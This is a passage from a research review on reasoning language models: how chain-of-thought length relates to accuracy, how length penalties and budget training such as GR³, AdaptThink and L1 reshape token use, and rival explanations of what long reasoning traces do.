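Carlon and colleagues also stopped models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048, 76.6% after 8,192 and 76.8% with its complete traces. A trace taken from a different question lowered accuracy by about 18 points, so extra text alone did not produce the gain. In the small maze models, by contrast, swapped traces worked as well as correct ones.

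Other budget curves fall at large budgets, often because of which traces are included in the average. A common method averages only over traces still running at each budget. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four traces are running and three have a correct answer. When two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among the remaining traces falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

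They separated this effect from real changes in answers by following the same traces from one budget to the next. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 7B R1 model's running traces fell by 4.4 points. Accuracy improved by 20.0 points in the traces that kept running, but the loss of finished traces lowered the average by 24.4. The traces that kept running improved over this range in all six models they tested. When they extended the limit to 16,384 tokens for the 1.5B model, the estimated improvement was still positive, at 7.9 points, but the uncertainty included zero, so their data provide weaker evidence about very long traces.

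Comparing effort settings needs similar care. Carlon and colleagues let gpt-oss models finish at low or medium effort, then cut off a high-effort trace for the same question at the same length. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. But when the researchers compared the runs at 512 tokens, most of the lower-effort lead came from questions that only the lower-effort run had finished. Where neither run had finished, the differences were small and went in both directions. The lead therefore does not necessarily mean that lower effort produces better reasoning per token, and high effort could still be more accurate if allowed to finish.

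### One long trace or several short ones

Even where longer traces help, splitting the same tokens among separate attempts might work better. In the earlier worked example, a model solved a hard problem 20% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 60% of the time with 8,000. Eight independent short attempts use as many tokens as the long one, and the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%. The short attempts are therefore the better choice if a reliable checker, such as a complete set of tests for a program, can identify a right answer. They may do worse than the long attempt if the answer is chosen by majority vote, because each has only a 20% chance of being right.

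If each short attempt succeeds only 1% of the time, eight attempts will include a correct answer less than 8% of the time, and an even chance of getting one takes 69 attempts. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) therefore argues that the gains from parallel sampling level off once a model has solved the problems it already gets right fairly often, and that further progress requires more computation on each answer.

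In most direct comparisons at equal compute, attempts that build on earlier ones do better than independent attempts. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open models on three benchmarks, and chains that refined previous attempts beat voting among independent attempts in 95.6% of the configurations. In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports about 0.34 accuracy for one 60,000-token attempt. With 160,000 tokens, repeated checking and revision reached about 0.49, and parallel attempts about 0.45. Sixteen rounds of revision in each of up to 16 parallel threads did best, using up to 7.6 million tokens. Parallel attempts do take less time than sequential ones.

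These sequential methods differ from one long trace because the model completes an answer and then starts a new round with that answer in its context. Their results show that later work can benefit from earlier work, as the theory of depth would suggest, but not that a model would use 160,000 tokens equally well in one uninterrupted trace.

Wrong attempts run long, and a method that takes little compute can also make use of this. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hassid and colleagues in which the shortest of several traces for a question was often more reliable than the longest. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) describes Hassid and colleagues' method as starting several traces in parallel and stopping once enough of them have finished. This can work even if length itself doesn't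 make answers worse, because a trace that finishes quickly is less likely to have run into difficulty. It doesn't follow that cutting a long trace short would improve its answer.

### Where the gains stop

Public measurements of the newest commercial models mostly compare effort settings. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, scores models on an index that combines several benchmarks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a set of interactive environments, both with standard software, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. The table shows results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

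| Effort | Artificial Analysis index | ARC-AGI-3, notes only | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 43 | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 52 | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 55 | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 55 | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 57 | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the index, going from low to medium effort added 9 points, and going from high to max added 2. On ARC-AGI-3, preserving the reasoning mattered more than any change in effort, and once it was preserved, more effort added little. In the standard setup, the model scored lower with low effort than with no reasoning, so some reasoning doesn't always beat none.

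These results don't measure the effect of trace length alone. In the standard setup, the whole run cost $49,791 with no reasoning and $26,098 at max effort, so more effort per step probably meant fewer steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 also did best below its top setting, at high effort rather than max, on Vending-Bench, a long simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business.

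Estimates of how much accuracy open models lose by thinking too long vary between studies. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) samples 16 answers from each of six models at every 256th token. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after the point of highest measured accuracy, and the resulting loss ranged from 5.6 to 13.4 points. Zhou and colleagues found that stopping earlier could improve accuracy much less. Even a rule that used the correct answer to stop each trace at its best checkpoint gained only 1.8 points for the 1.5B R1 model and 2.5 for the 7B one, while saving 39% of the tokens.

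Sampling noise probably explains part of the difference. Suppose a trace has a steady 50% chance of giving the right answer at every point. If 16 answers are sampled at each of about 32 points, the best point would show roughly 75% accuracy by luck, and later reasoning would appear to lower accuracy by 25 percentage points. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses a reference with a similar bias, which stops each trace at its first correct answer and so keeps every lucky guess. Ordinary scaling stays below that reference but still improves with more computation.

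Writing more helps most while a model is still working toward an answer, as Qwen3.5-4B was for tens of thousands of tokens on AIME. Once the model has a correct answer, further tokens mostly just use more computation. In Zhou and colleagues' data, a good stopping rule would mainly save computation, with a much smaller gain in accuracy. So far, writing more has clearly hurt only on a small number of problems where a model repeatedly abandons a correct answer, and on questions with tempting irrelevant material. Nobody has yet published experiments with randomized token budgets for the strongest models of late 2026 on problems hard enough to make them fail, so it is still unknown when extra tokens stop helping those models.

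## Training and settings that tie length to need

Training that rewards only the final answer does not discourage a model from generating tokens that make no difference to that answer. Developers can discourage this by penalizing token use during training. They can also train the model to keep to a length specified by a user or developer.

### What a price per token changes

Let c be the price of one token, measured in chance of a correct answer, and suppose that a model that continues will write M more tokens on average. Continuing then has an expected reward of P(correct if it continues) − c × M, while stopping has an expected reward of P(correct if it stops now). The tokens already written cost the same either way, so they drop out. The model earns more by stopping when

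P(correct if it continues) − P(correct if it stops now) < c × M.

The table applies the rule to the earlier examples, in which continuing meant 7,000 more tokens. It also includes a third price, much higher than the two used before.

| Problem | Gain from continuing, in points | c = 0.000002 (cost 1.4 points) | c = 0.00001 (cost 7 points) | c = 0.00006 (cost 42 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard | 40 | continue | continue | stop |
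| easy | 2 | continue | stop | stop |
| already settled | 0 | stop | stop | stop |
| unsolvable | 0 | stop | stop | stop |
| spoiled by second thoughts | −10 | stop | stop | stop |

With any length penalty between about 0.000003 and 0.000057, the rule stops reasoning early on the easy problem but not on the hard one. Above that range, it also stops early on the hard problem, and accuracy there falls from 60% to 20%, while accuracy on the easy problem stays at 90%. A developer who tested only easy problems would not notice that the penalty was too high.

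*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B with a length penalty of 0.005 per token, which was far too high. After 50 steps, the average response on GSM8K had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. This still increased the reward, because saving 49 tokens counted as much as 24.5 points of accuracy and only 18.3 points were lost. The model lost about a seventh of its correct answers on MultiArith, the easiest of the four tests, and almost half on GSM-Hard, the hardest.

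### How GRPO distorts the price

GRPO can greatly amplify a small length penalty. Suppose the penalty is c per token and a model writes four wrong responses to a problem, two of 500 tokens and two of 5,000. Their rewards are −500c and −5,000c. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the short responses get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, whatever the value of c. The model therefore learns to write less on a problem it has not yet solved, as strongly as it would learn to prefer right answers if two of the four were right.

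Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tried additive length penalties of several strengths. At every strength, responses quickly became shorter and the task reward fell.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, describe the same distortion when every response is correct. If the penalized rewards are spread evenly, dividing by their standard deviation gives the shortest response an advantage of √3 at any penalty strength. Accuracy fell sharply when they included this step, so they left it out.

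### Charging only correct answers

Arora and Zanette's method gives a wrong response nothing and a correct one

1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation come from the correct responses to the same question, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. With α = 0.2, a correct response of average length earns 0.9, and no correct response earns less than 0.8. A short trace can therefore beat a long one only if it is right more than 80% as often. On the easy problem, 90% against 92% meets this condition. On the hard problem, 20% against 60% does not, so the penalty can't push the model toward the short trace.

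They also prove that the best model under this reward is as accurate as the best model without it. But the proof assumes the model can learn its responses to each question separately. Such a model could memorize the shortest correct response to every training question, so the proof doesn't guarantee equal accuracy on new questions.

Li and colleagues' method, GR³, multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length:

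1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group).

They used α = 0.33. In the earlier group of four, the short correct response then gets a reward of 0.94 and the long correct one 0.63. Their advantages are +1.35 and +0.57, and each wrong response has −0.96. GRPO still reinforces both correct responses, but the effects on the decision to stop after token 500 no longer cancel. The advantages of the two short responses sum to +0.39, which makes stopping more likely, and those of the two long responses sum to −0.39, which makes continuing less likely.

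After 800 training steps in Li and colleagues' comparison, Arora and Zanette's penalty had reduced accuracy on MATH-500 to 76.0% or 60.5%, depending on its strength, while ordinary GRPO reached 87.2% and GR³ 88.7%. One likely reason is that the penalty divides by the standard deviation of length. Even if correct responses differ by only a few tokens, the shorter ones still earn noticeably more reward, so training keeps favoring shorter responses. Under GR³, the difference in reward shrinks as the lengths converge. Arora and Zanette's own experiments ran for only 100 steps.

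GR³ is weaker where quality is a matter of degree, as in creative writing. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, compared it with training on quality alone. GR³ used about a third fewer tokens but kept only 75.5% of the improvement in one model and 70.2% in another. Their own method computes advantages from quality first, then adds a bonus only for the shorter responses among the better ones. It kept roughly all of the improvement at similar lengths.

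A length penalty applied only to correct answers does not discourage long responses to problems the model never solves. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports this kind of result. Training made the shortest responses on easy problems much shorter, while the longest responses, often on unsolved problems, still reached the length limit. The paper interprets this as selective compression. Response length certainly tracks difficulty here, but the tokens spent on responses cut off before an answer were also the least useful.

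### Learning whether to think at all

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, put a price on the decision to think instead of on each token. Their model can skip its trace by writing the marker that ends thinking as its first token. A response that does so earns a bonus δ, right or wrong, so training favors skipping when

P(correct without thinking) + δ > P(correct with thinking).

With δ = 0.05, thinking has to raise accuracy by more than five percentage points. In the worked example, the model would think on the hard problem but not on the easy or unsolvable ones.

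The starting model almost never skipped its trace, so ordinary sampling would have given it almost no short responses to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced half of the training responses to begin with the end marker. They then varied the bonus for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

| Bonus δ | GSM8K: skipped, accuracy | MATH-500: skipped, accuracy | AIME 2024: skipped, accuracy |
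|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0%, 79.0% | 0%, 80.6% | 0%, 29.4% |
| 0 | 70.4%, 84.6% | 50.0%, 86.0% | 0.2%, 34.8% |
| 0.05 | 86.9%, 83.1% | 76.8%, 82.0% | 40.4%, 31.0% |
| 0.1 | 91.7%, 82.5% | 90.4%, 78.2% | 83.5%, 26.7% |

Raising the bonus from 0 to 0.1 reduced accuracy by 2 points on the easiest test and by about 8 on each of the other two, as the rule predicts when the bonus is too large. More surprisingly, the model trained with no bonus skipped thinking on most grade-school problems and on almost no AIME problems, even though its reward depended only on the answer. Once training included short responses, a final-answer reward was enough to teach the model much of the choice between thinking and skipping it.

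Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, train a model to make a similar choice using two control tokens, one for a short answer and one for a long trace. GRPO divides the loss by the length of the response, so a single control token at the start of a 5,000-token response would have very little weight. They therefore compute the loss for the control token separately from the loss for the rest of the response. Without this separation, their model collapsed during training. Their method reduced the use of long traces by 50% to 90% on three mathematics tests.

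### Charging for what follows the answer

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trains a model in two stages. The model first imitates either the shortest of its own correct responses to each problem or responses with the closing summary removed. Reinforcement learning then applies a penalty equal to the share of the response after the first correct answer. If a model reaches the right answer at token 1,000 and checks it until token 4,000, it loses 0.75 of its reward. There is no penalty for tokens before the first correct answer, or for any tokens if the final answer is wrong.

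The trained model has no answer key when it is in use, so it has to learn when to check its answer. Suppose the answer is right with probability q, a check would take up a share r of the response, and the check would fix a wrong answer with probability f. If checking never spoils a right answer, a check is worthwhile when (1 − q) × f > q × r. With f = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the model should check an answer that is 50% likely to be right (0.25 against 0.10) but not one that is 90% likely to be right (0.05 against 0.18).

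### Savings on easy and hard problems

The table compares GR³ with ordinary GRPO from the same starting model, and each of the other two methods with its own model before training. GR³ and AdaptThink used the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation. The two-stage method used Qwen3-8B, and its figures are for the version that removes summaries.

| Method | Test | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR³ | MATH-500 | 5,006 → 1,764 (−65%) | 92.1% → 94.0% |
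| GR³ | AIME 2024 | 11,079 → 7,923 (−28%) | 57.1% → 60.1% |
| GR³ | AIME 2025 | 12,540 → 8,582 (−32%) | 44.7% → 46.9% |
| two-stage | MATH-500 | 4,837 → 2,403 (−50%) | 93.6% → 93.8% |
| two-stage | AIME 2024 | 14,191 → 9,583 (−32%) | 75.5% → 73.2% |
| two-stage | AIME 2025 | 17,402 → 11,965 (−31%) | 68.5% → 62.4% |
| AdaptThink | GSM8K | 682 → 309 (−55%) | 87.9% → 91.0% |
| AdaptThink | MATH-500 | 3,674 → 1,875 (−49%) | 90.2% → 92.0% |
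| AdaptThink | AIME 2024 | 10,306 → 8,599 (−17%) | 53.5% → 55.6% |

All three methods cut a larger share of tokens on the easier tests. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern for another method, with savings of 67.0% on GSM8K, 57.5% on MATH-500 and 20.0% on AIME 2025. The pattern also appears within MATH-500, where AdaptThink mostly skipped thinking on problems at difficulty level 1 and thought more often at each higher level, up to level 5.

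The GR³ experiment is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the length factor. GRPO raised the starting model's average response length on MATH-500 from 3,994 tokens to 5,006, but accuracy stayed at 92.1%. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) also finds that, as training goes on, models write more on problems they already solve. In the starting model, AIME 2024 responses were 3.3 times as long as those on MATH-500. The ratio fell to 2.2 under GRPO and rose to 4.5 under GR³, which fits the DeepSeek researchers' conjecture about training with a token budget.

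Using fewer tokens at about the same accuracy doesn't prove good allocation, since trimming every trace might work as well. *Correct, Concise and Complete* tests for this by comparing its two-stage method with a penalty that depends only on length and begins at 8,000 tokens. Both methods averaged a little over 5,900 tokens across seven tests. On AIME 2025 they used almost exactly the same number, but the two-stage method scored 62.4% against 58.9%, so it evidently made better choices about which tokens to drop. It still scored 6 points below the starting model, so some of the dropped tokens had been useful. Lowering the limit from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens during training brought AIME 2025 down to 55.5% and left MATH-500 at 93.4%.

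Larger token reductions on easier tests are also better evidence that a model tracks difficulty than that it uses tokens where they help. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that giving more tokens to problems with lower accuracy is a poor way to target the problems where length affects accuracy. Its training runs were also unstable. When Qwen3-4B was rewarded for short responses, their length fell at first and then rose again, mainly because wrong responses got longer.

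### Budgets and effort settings

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) let the user choose how long the model reasons. They add a sentence such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem, with a random target between 100 and 4,000. The reward is 1 for a correct answer minus 0.0003 for every token above or below the target, so missing it by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. A second version treats the target as a maximum and gives correct answers more reward the further they stay below it.

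The exact version gives easy and hard problems the same target length, so it doesn't adapt to the problem. This makes it useful as an experiment, because length no longer depends on whether the model is stuck. Accuracy on mathematics rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the length. The maximum version can save tokens on easy problems, and it often did better than the exact version with as few as half the tokens.

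Developers of commercial models rarely describe how they train models to control the length of their reasoning. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), from the South Korean company Naver, is an exception. Naver used both of Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards, with five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. It trained the model for about 300 steps to match a target length, then for about 100 more to use fewer tokens than the target when it could.

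Users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pick an effort level rather than a number of tokens. With automatic routing, a system separate from the answering model makes the choice. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a router sent each question to a fast model or a reasoning model, depending on the question's complexity, the need for tools and what the user asked for.

Neither company has published the reward used to train these behaviors or stated whether it includes a penalty for token use. A low effort setting could therefore correspond to a large penalty per token, a short target length or just a learned style of answering. These would have different effects on hard problems, and the setting's name is not enough to tell which one applies.

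Outsiders can count a model's tokens even when its reasoning trace is hidden. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on generated logic puzzles for which they could calculate the work required. The models averaged between 13.7 and 127.0 tokens per unit of work. Most of the variation between models came from this average rate, and much less came from whether the rate rose or fell on larger puzzles. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate, at 76% and 75%, but averaged 6,232 and 14,416 tokens. The models were mainly from 2025, but the results show that products that all "think longer" on harder problems can differ widely in how many tokens they use.

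### Savings on unfamiliar problems

Samineni and colleagues attribute longer responses to the way GRPO spreads and scales its advantages, and think people mistake the added length for better reasoning. Members of the same group, including Kalwar, raise a related objection about shorter responses. They argue that further training fits the model more closely to one distribution of problems, and that a model needs fewer intermediate tokens on problems it has fitted closely. If that is the whole explanation, responses to unfamiliar problems should either be no shorter than before the further training, or be shorter but less accurate.

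*Hint Tuning* (2026) supports the objection. Its method shortened responses most on mathematics problems similar to its training data, less on newer mathematics problems, and hardly at all in other domains. Accuracy held up, so the model seems to have reverted to its earlier behavior outside the range of its training.

But responses also get shorter when a model is very unlikely to have closely fitted the distribution of test questions. Fatemi and colleagues trained models on only eight mathematics problems, too few to teach the distribution of questions in law or medicine, and responses still became shorter and more accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of subjects. Training on mathematics alone with the two-stage method cut token use by 45% on commonsense questions and 32% on graduate-level science, with slightly higher accuracy on both. It cut token use by only 8%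 on programming, although programming is arguably closer to mathematics than commonsense questions are.

Some of this shortening would have happened without a length penalty. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with JET, which adds truncated traces and a length reward to DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They also trained the same models with DAPO alone.

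| Model | Tokens saved on mathematics: DAPO, JET | Tokens saved on other tests: DAPO, JET |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.0%, 29.8% | 30.6%, 39.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7.2%, 26.3% | 14.3%, 14.9% |

For the larger model, JET's additions saved 19 points more than DAPO on mathematics but less than 1 point more elsewhere, which roughly fits the objection. But JET was more accurate than DAPO on the other tests, at 60.9% against 58.5%, so its training carried over in some form.

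Results for AdaptThink conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that their 7B model used 32% fewer tokens on MMLU without losing accuracy. Han and colleagues found that it used 18% fewer tokens on a subset of MMLU but lost 2.8 points of accuracy, and that it lost 3.1 points on graduate-level science.

Higher scores on unfamiliar tests can also mislead. *ExpThink* (2026) raised a 1.5B model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 16.0% to 25.4%, about the accuracy of random guessing. Before this training, the model probably gave no answer to many questions, and the shorter responses may have fixed only that problem.

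The objection therefore can't be the whole explanation, but part of what a length reward teaches does seem tied to familiar kinds of problem. These studies can't show how large that part is, because they don't measure how much a test differs from everything the model was trained on. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that efficiency scores can't show whether reasoning adapts, and recommends paired tests in which the experimenter changes information relevant to the problem. To test trace length this way, an experimenter could add one necessary step to an unfamiliar type of problem, then check whether the model writes more and still answers correctly.

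### What the final-answer reward had left out

Developers can train a model to allocate tokens better, at least on mathematics. The two-stage method did better than a plain length penalty with the same number of tokens, and GR³ made responses much shorter on easier problems while accuracy rose on hard ones. The same experiments show that final-answer training had not taught models to allocate tokens this well. GRPO added a thousand tokens per problem on MATH-500 without improving accuracy, and a small change to its reward cut responses by more than that amount.

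Final-answer training can produce some adaptivity. The models already wrote several times as much on AIME as on MATH-500 before any length penalty was added, and AdaptThink learned to skip thinking mainly on easy problems, even without a bonus for skipping it. Ordinary training lacked a length penalty and enough short attempts for the model to learn when a short attempt is sufficient. Adaptivity remains weakest on problems the model can't solve, because most of the successful methods penalize length only in correct answers and so never teach the model to give up.

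## Competing explanations of what longer generations do

How much of a trace a developer can safely cut depends on what its tokens do. The explanations discussed so far are that long traces can carry out serial computation, result from biased training formulas, reflect distance from the training data, or show that the model is struggling. Four others concern the trace's content. The model may be using the text to search for a solution. It may be adding text that makes a right answer more likely, regardless of what the text means. It may be drawing on solutions that training stored in its weights, or continuing to write after it has settled on an answer. These explanations predict different results when an experimenter removes, replaces or adds tokens, or gives the model unfamiliar problems.

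### Search and checking in the text

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, identify four habits that make a long trace useful: checking a result (verification), dropping an approach that has failed (backtracking), breaking the problem into parts (subgoal setting), and working from the desired result toward the starting point (backward chaining).

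In a Countdown puzzle, for example, a model might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. It could try 25 + 30 − 3 − 4 = 48, find that this is too high, and go back and try other combinations until it reaches (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Every failed attempt adds tokens, so a puzzle that takes more attempts gets a longer trace. If models work this way, at least part of a trace's length reflects work the problem required.

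Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with the same PPO reinforcement learning. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Qwen already verified its work and backtracked fairly often beforehand, while Llama rarely did. They then fine-tuned Llama on traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these two habits and two others, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. The reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking in the fine-tuned Llama and weakened the other two habits.

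As a control, they fine-tuned Llama on equally long traces of placeholder tokens. It stayed at roughly 30% to 35%, so training it to write more was not enough to improve it. This counts against the view in the blog post *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces* that traces probably help because a longer prompt gives the model more computation.

Training on traces with the right habits but wrong solutions worked as well as training on traces with correct solutions. Kambhampati and colleagues, who object to inferring such behaviors from familiar phrases in a model's traces, could take this as support, since the form of the examples mattered more than their correctness. But a wrong solution can still teach a model how to search, and reinforcement learning can then favor the searches that succeed. A better test would pair each puzzle with a trace that has the same habits but comes from a different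 puzzle, as in the swapped-trace maze experiments. If Llama improved just as much while still writing about the wrong numbers, the search in its text could not be the reason.

### Sentences that change the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested how individual sentences in a reasoning trace affect the final answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence, they had the model continue the trace 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They then compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a new sentence of different meaning.

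Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked changed the final answer most, while recalled facts and calculations changed it less. Calculations can still be useful, but replacing one line of arithmetic rarely changes the outcome because, once the plan is to convert a number to decimal, the model will do the conversion whichever sentence comes next.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates that five digits at four bits each make 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Its chance of ending with the right answer declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply in sentence 13, when it starts to convert the number to decimal. It gets 419,430, which takes 19 bits. Because this conflicts with 20, it rechecks both conversions and finds that the 20-bit version has a leading zero.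 This is search and checking of the kind Gandhi and colleagues describe, and it corrected the answer.

A common alternative is to force the model to answer immediately after each sentence. This misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has not yet done the conversion. Resampling instead lets the model continue reasoning, which shows the final answer it is likely to reach.

Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary. They chose problems whose outcome was uncertain, and they analyzed only the part of each trace before the model converged on an answer. Their results are good evidence that some sentences steer a trace, but they don't show how much of an ordinary trace does so. Kambhampati and colleagues criticize people who read traces as explanations, and they explicitly exempt this line of work from that criticism.

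### A learned addition to the prompt

Kambhampati and colleagues offer an explanation of their own, which they call speculative. Let T be the task, PA some added text (a "prompt augmentation"), and Sol(y, T) the statement that the output y solves the task. For a given task, there may be an addition for which

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T)).

In words, the model is more likely to solve the task with the added text than without it. A reasoning model has learned to write helpful text for itself, so PA is a function of the task and the model.

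The inequality does not require the added text to mean anything to a reader. Kambhampati and colleagues point to jailbreaks, in which strings that look like nonsense get a model to break its rules. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares the tokens to words that people mumble to jog their memory. His group also fine-tuned models on question-answering data with incorrect traces and correct answers, and these models outperformed models trained on correct traces. In another of the group's studies, R1's long, meandering traces produced the most accurate distilled models, but people rated those traces lowest for interpretability. The low ratings concern only readability, since working that is very hard to follow can still be essential to the answer.

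The inequality is too weak to be a competing explanation, because it holds for every trace that helps, whether the trace carries out long multiplication or searches. To make it a rival explanation, we have to add the claim that the relation between the trace's content and the solution doesn't matter. This stronger version is testable.

One question in the test set that Dilgren and Wiegreffe used describes a man who draws 5 pails of water every morning and 6 every afternoon. Each pail holds 5 liters, so he gets 55 liters a day. If the trace contains "5 + 6 = 11" and an experimenter changes the 11 to 12, a model that calculates with the written number should tend to change its answer to 60. If the words only prompt the model to recall information, there is no particular reason to expect 60. Finding 60 consistently over many such changes would refute the stronger version of the recall explanation,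 that the words only prompt recall, for this kind of problem.

Results so far vary by task. Swapped traces worked in the small maze models but failed in arithmetic with many dependent steps, and Qwen3-14B became less accurate when given a trace from another question. The stronger version therefore can't be true in general.

The intermediate tokens in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's latent reasoning models aren't words. When the models answered correctly, the researchers could decode a standard solution from these latent tokens 71% to 93% of the time, counting numbers already in the question. For wrong answers, the figure was 24% to 36%. The result is not very surprising, since the models were trained to replace written steps with latent tokens, but it shows that tokens people can't read can still hold ordinary intermediate results.

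*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that the tokens play an important part in producing the answer but do not faithfully explain the computation. This is compatible with the theory of serial computation, since a later step needs information that the model can use, whether or not a person can read it. William Merrill, who helped prove some of that theory's main theorems, told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees a meaningful chain of thought.

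### Verifier feedback stored in the weights

Kambhampati and colleagues also propose an explanation for where the ability comes from. When a developer samples many attempts, a verifier (a program that checks solutions) can pick one. With a final-answer reward, the verifier checks solutions during training instead, which they describe as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters".

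Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of its attempts. With ten attempts and a perfect verifier, it has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of producing at least one solution that passes. After training on the attempts that passed, a later version of the model might succeed 65% of the time on a single attempt, without a verifier.

Kambhampati thinks much of what looks like reasoning is retrieval. In his view, the model has absorbed many examples of solution steps and stitches them into a plausible result. This would explain why progress has been so steady in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the work. If he is right, removing the trace should lower performance only slightly on problems close to the training data, and extra tokens should help little on problems far from it.

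However, training could store answers, common sequences of steps, or a general procedure such as trying a candidate, testing it and going back. A model that learned such a procedure would be retrieving a method, which is compatible with the search explanation. Gandhi and colleagues saw what may be a case of this. Early in training, Qwen wrote verdicts such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment and stopped when it found the right one, so it was evidently still testing candidates.

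OpenAI's Bubeck rejects the retrieval account. He told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and he cited the company's May 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. The model worked without Lean, the proof checker. It can't have retrieved a whole proof that nobody had written, which rules out the simplest form of retrieval. It may still have assembled known steps in a new order, but so does much human mathematics. Until proponents of the retrieval account specify which new results it rules out, even major successes can't refute it. OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's trace, which can't settle the matter either.

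Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, suggests the more useful criterion of whether a system applies an algorithm reliably. Researchers can test this by making problems larger or less familiar, without first defining reasoning.

### How early models settle on an answer

Researchers measure when a model settles on its answer either by stopping the trace at many points and forcing an answer, or by training a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations.

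Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. Qwen3-4B's answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end on 97.7% of questions about which software tool to use, 58.6% of multiple-choice questions, and 19.4% of mathematics problems with numerical answers.

| Test | Accuracy | Answer never changed | Share of tokens after the last change |
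|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 39.2% | 49.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.1% | 35.5% | 45.7% |
| AIME 2026 | 72.7% | 27.2% | 16.4% |

An early answer is not always a sign of an easy question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, at least 34 of the 39.2 points must be wrong answers that the model never revised. AIME had the highest accuracy of the three, but its answers settled last, probably because they depend on long calculations. (The exam is short, so those figures are rough.)

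Goodfire compared recall questions with harder ones, using DeepSeek's R1 and gpt-oss-120b. It trained probes to predict the model's final answer, forced the model to answer, and had a second model read the trace and report whether the trace had reached a conclusion. On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe could often identify R1's final answer long before the second model could. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the second model both started near chance and improved together, which Goodfire takes as evidence of genuine reasoning.

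This contrast was weaker in gpt-oss-120b. Goodfire measured how differently the two kinds of accuracy rose over the trace, with 0 meaning they rose at the same rate. R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, while gpt-oss-120b scored 0.435 and 0.227. Some tokens were also unnecessary on hard questions. Stopping R1 on GPQA-Diamond when the probe reached 80% confidence saved half the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

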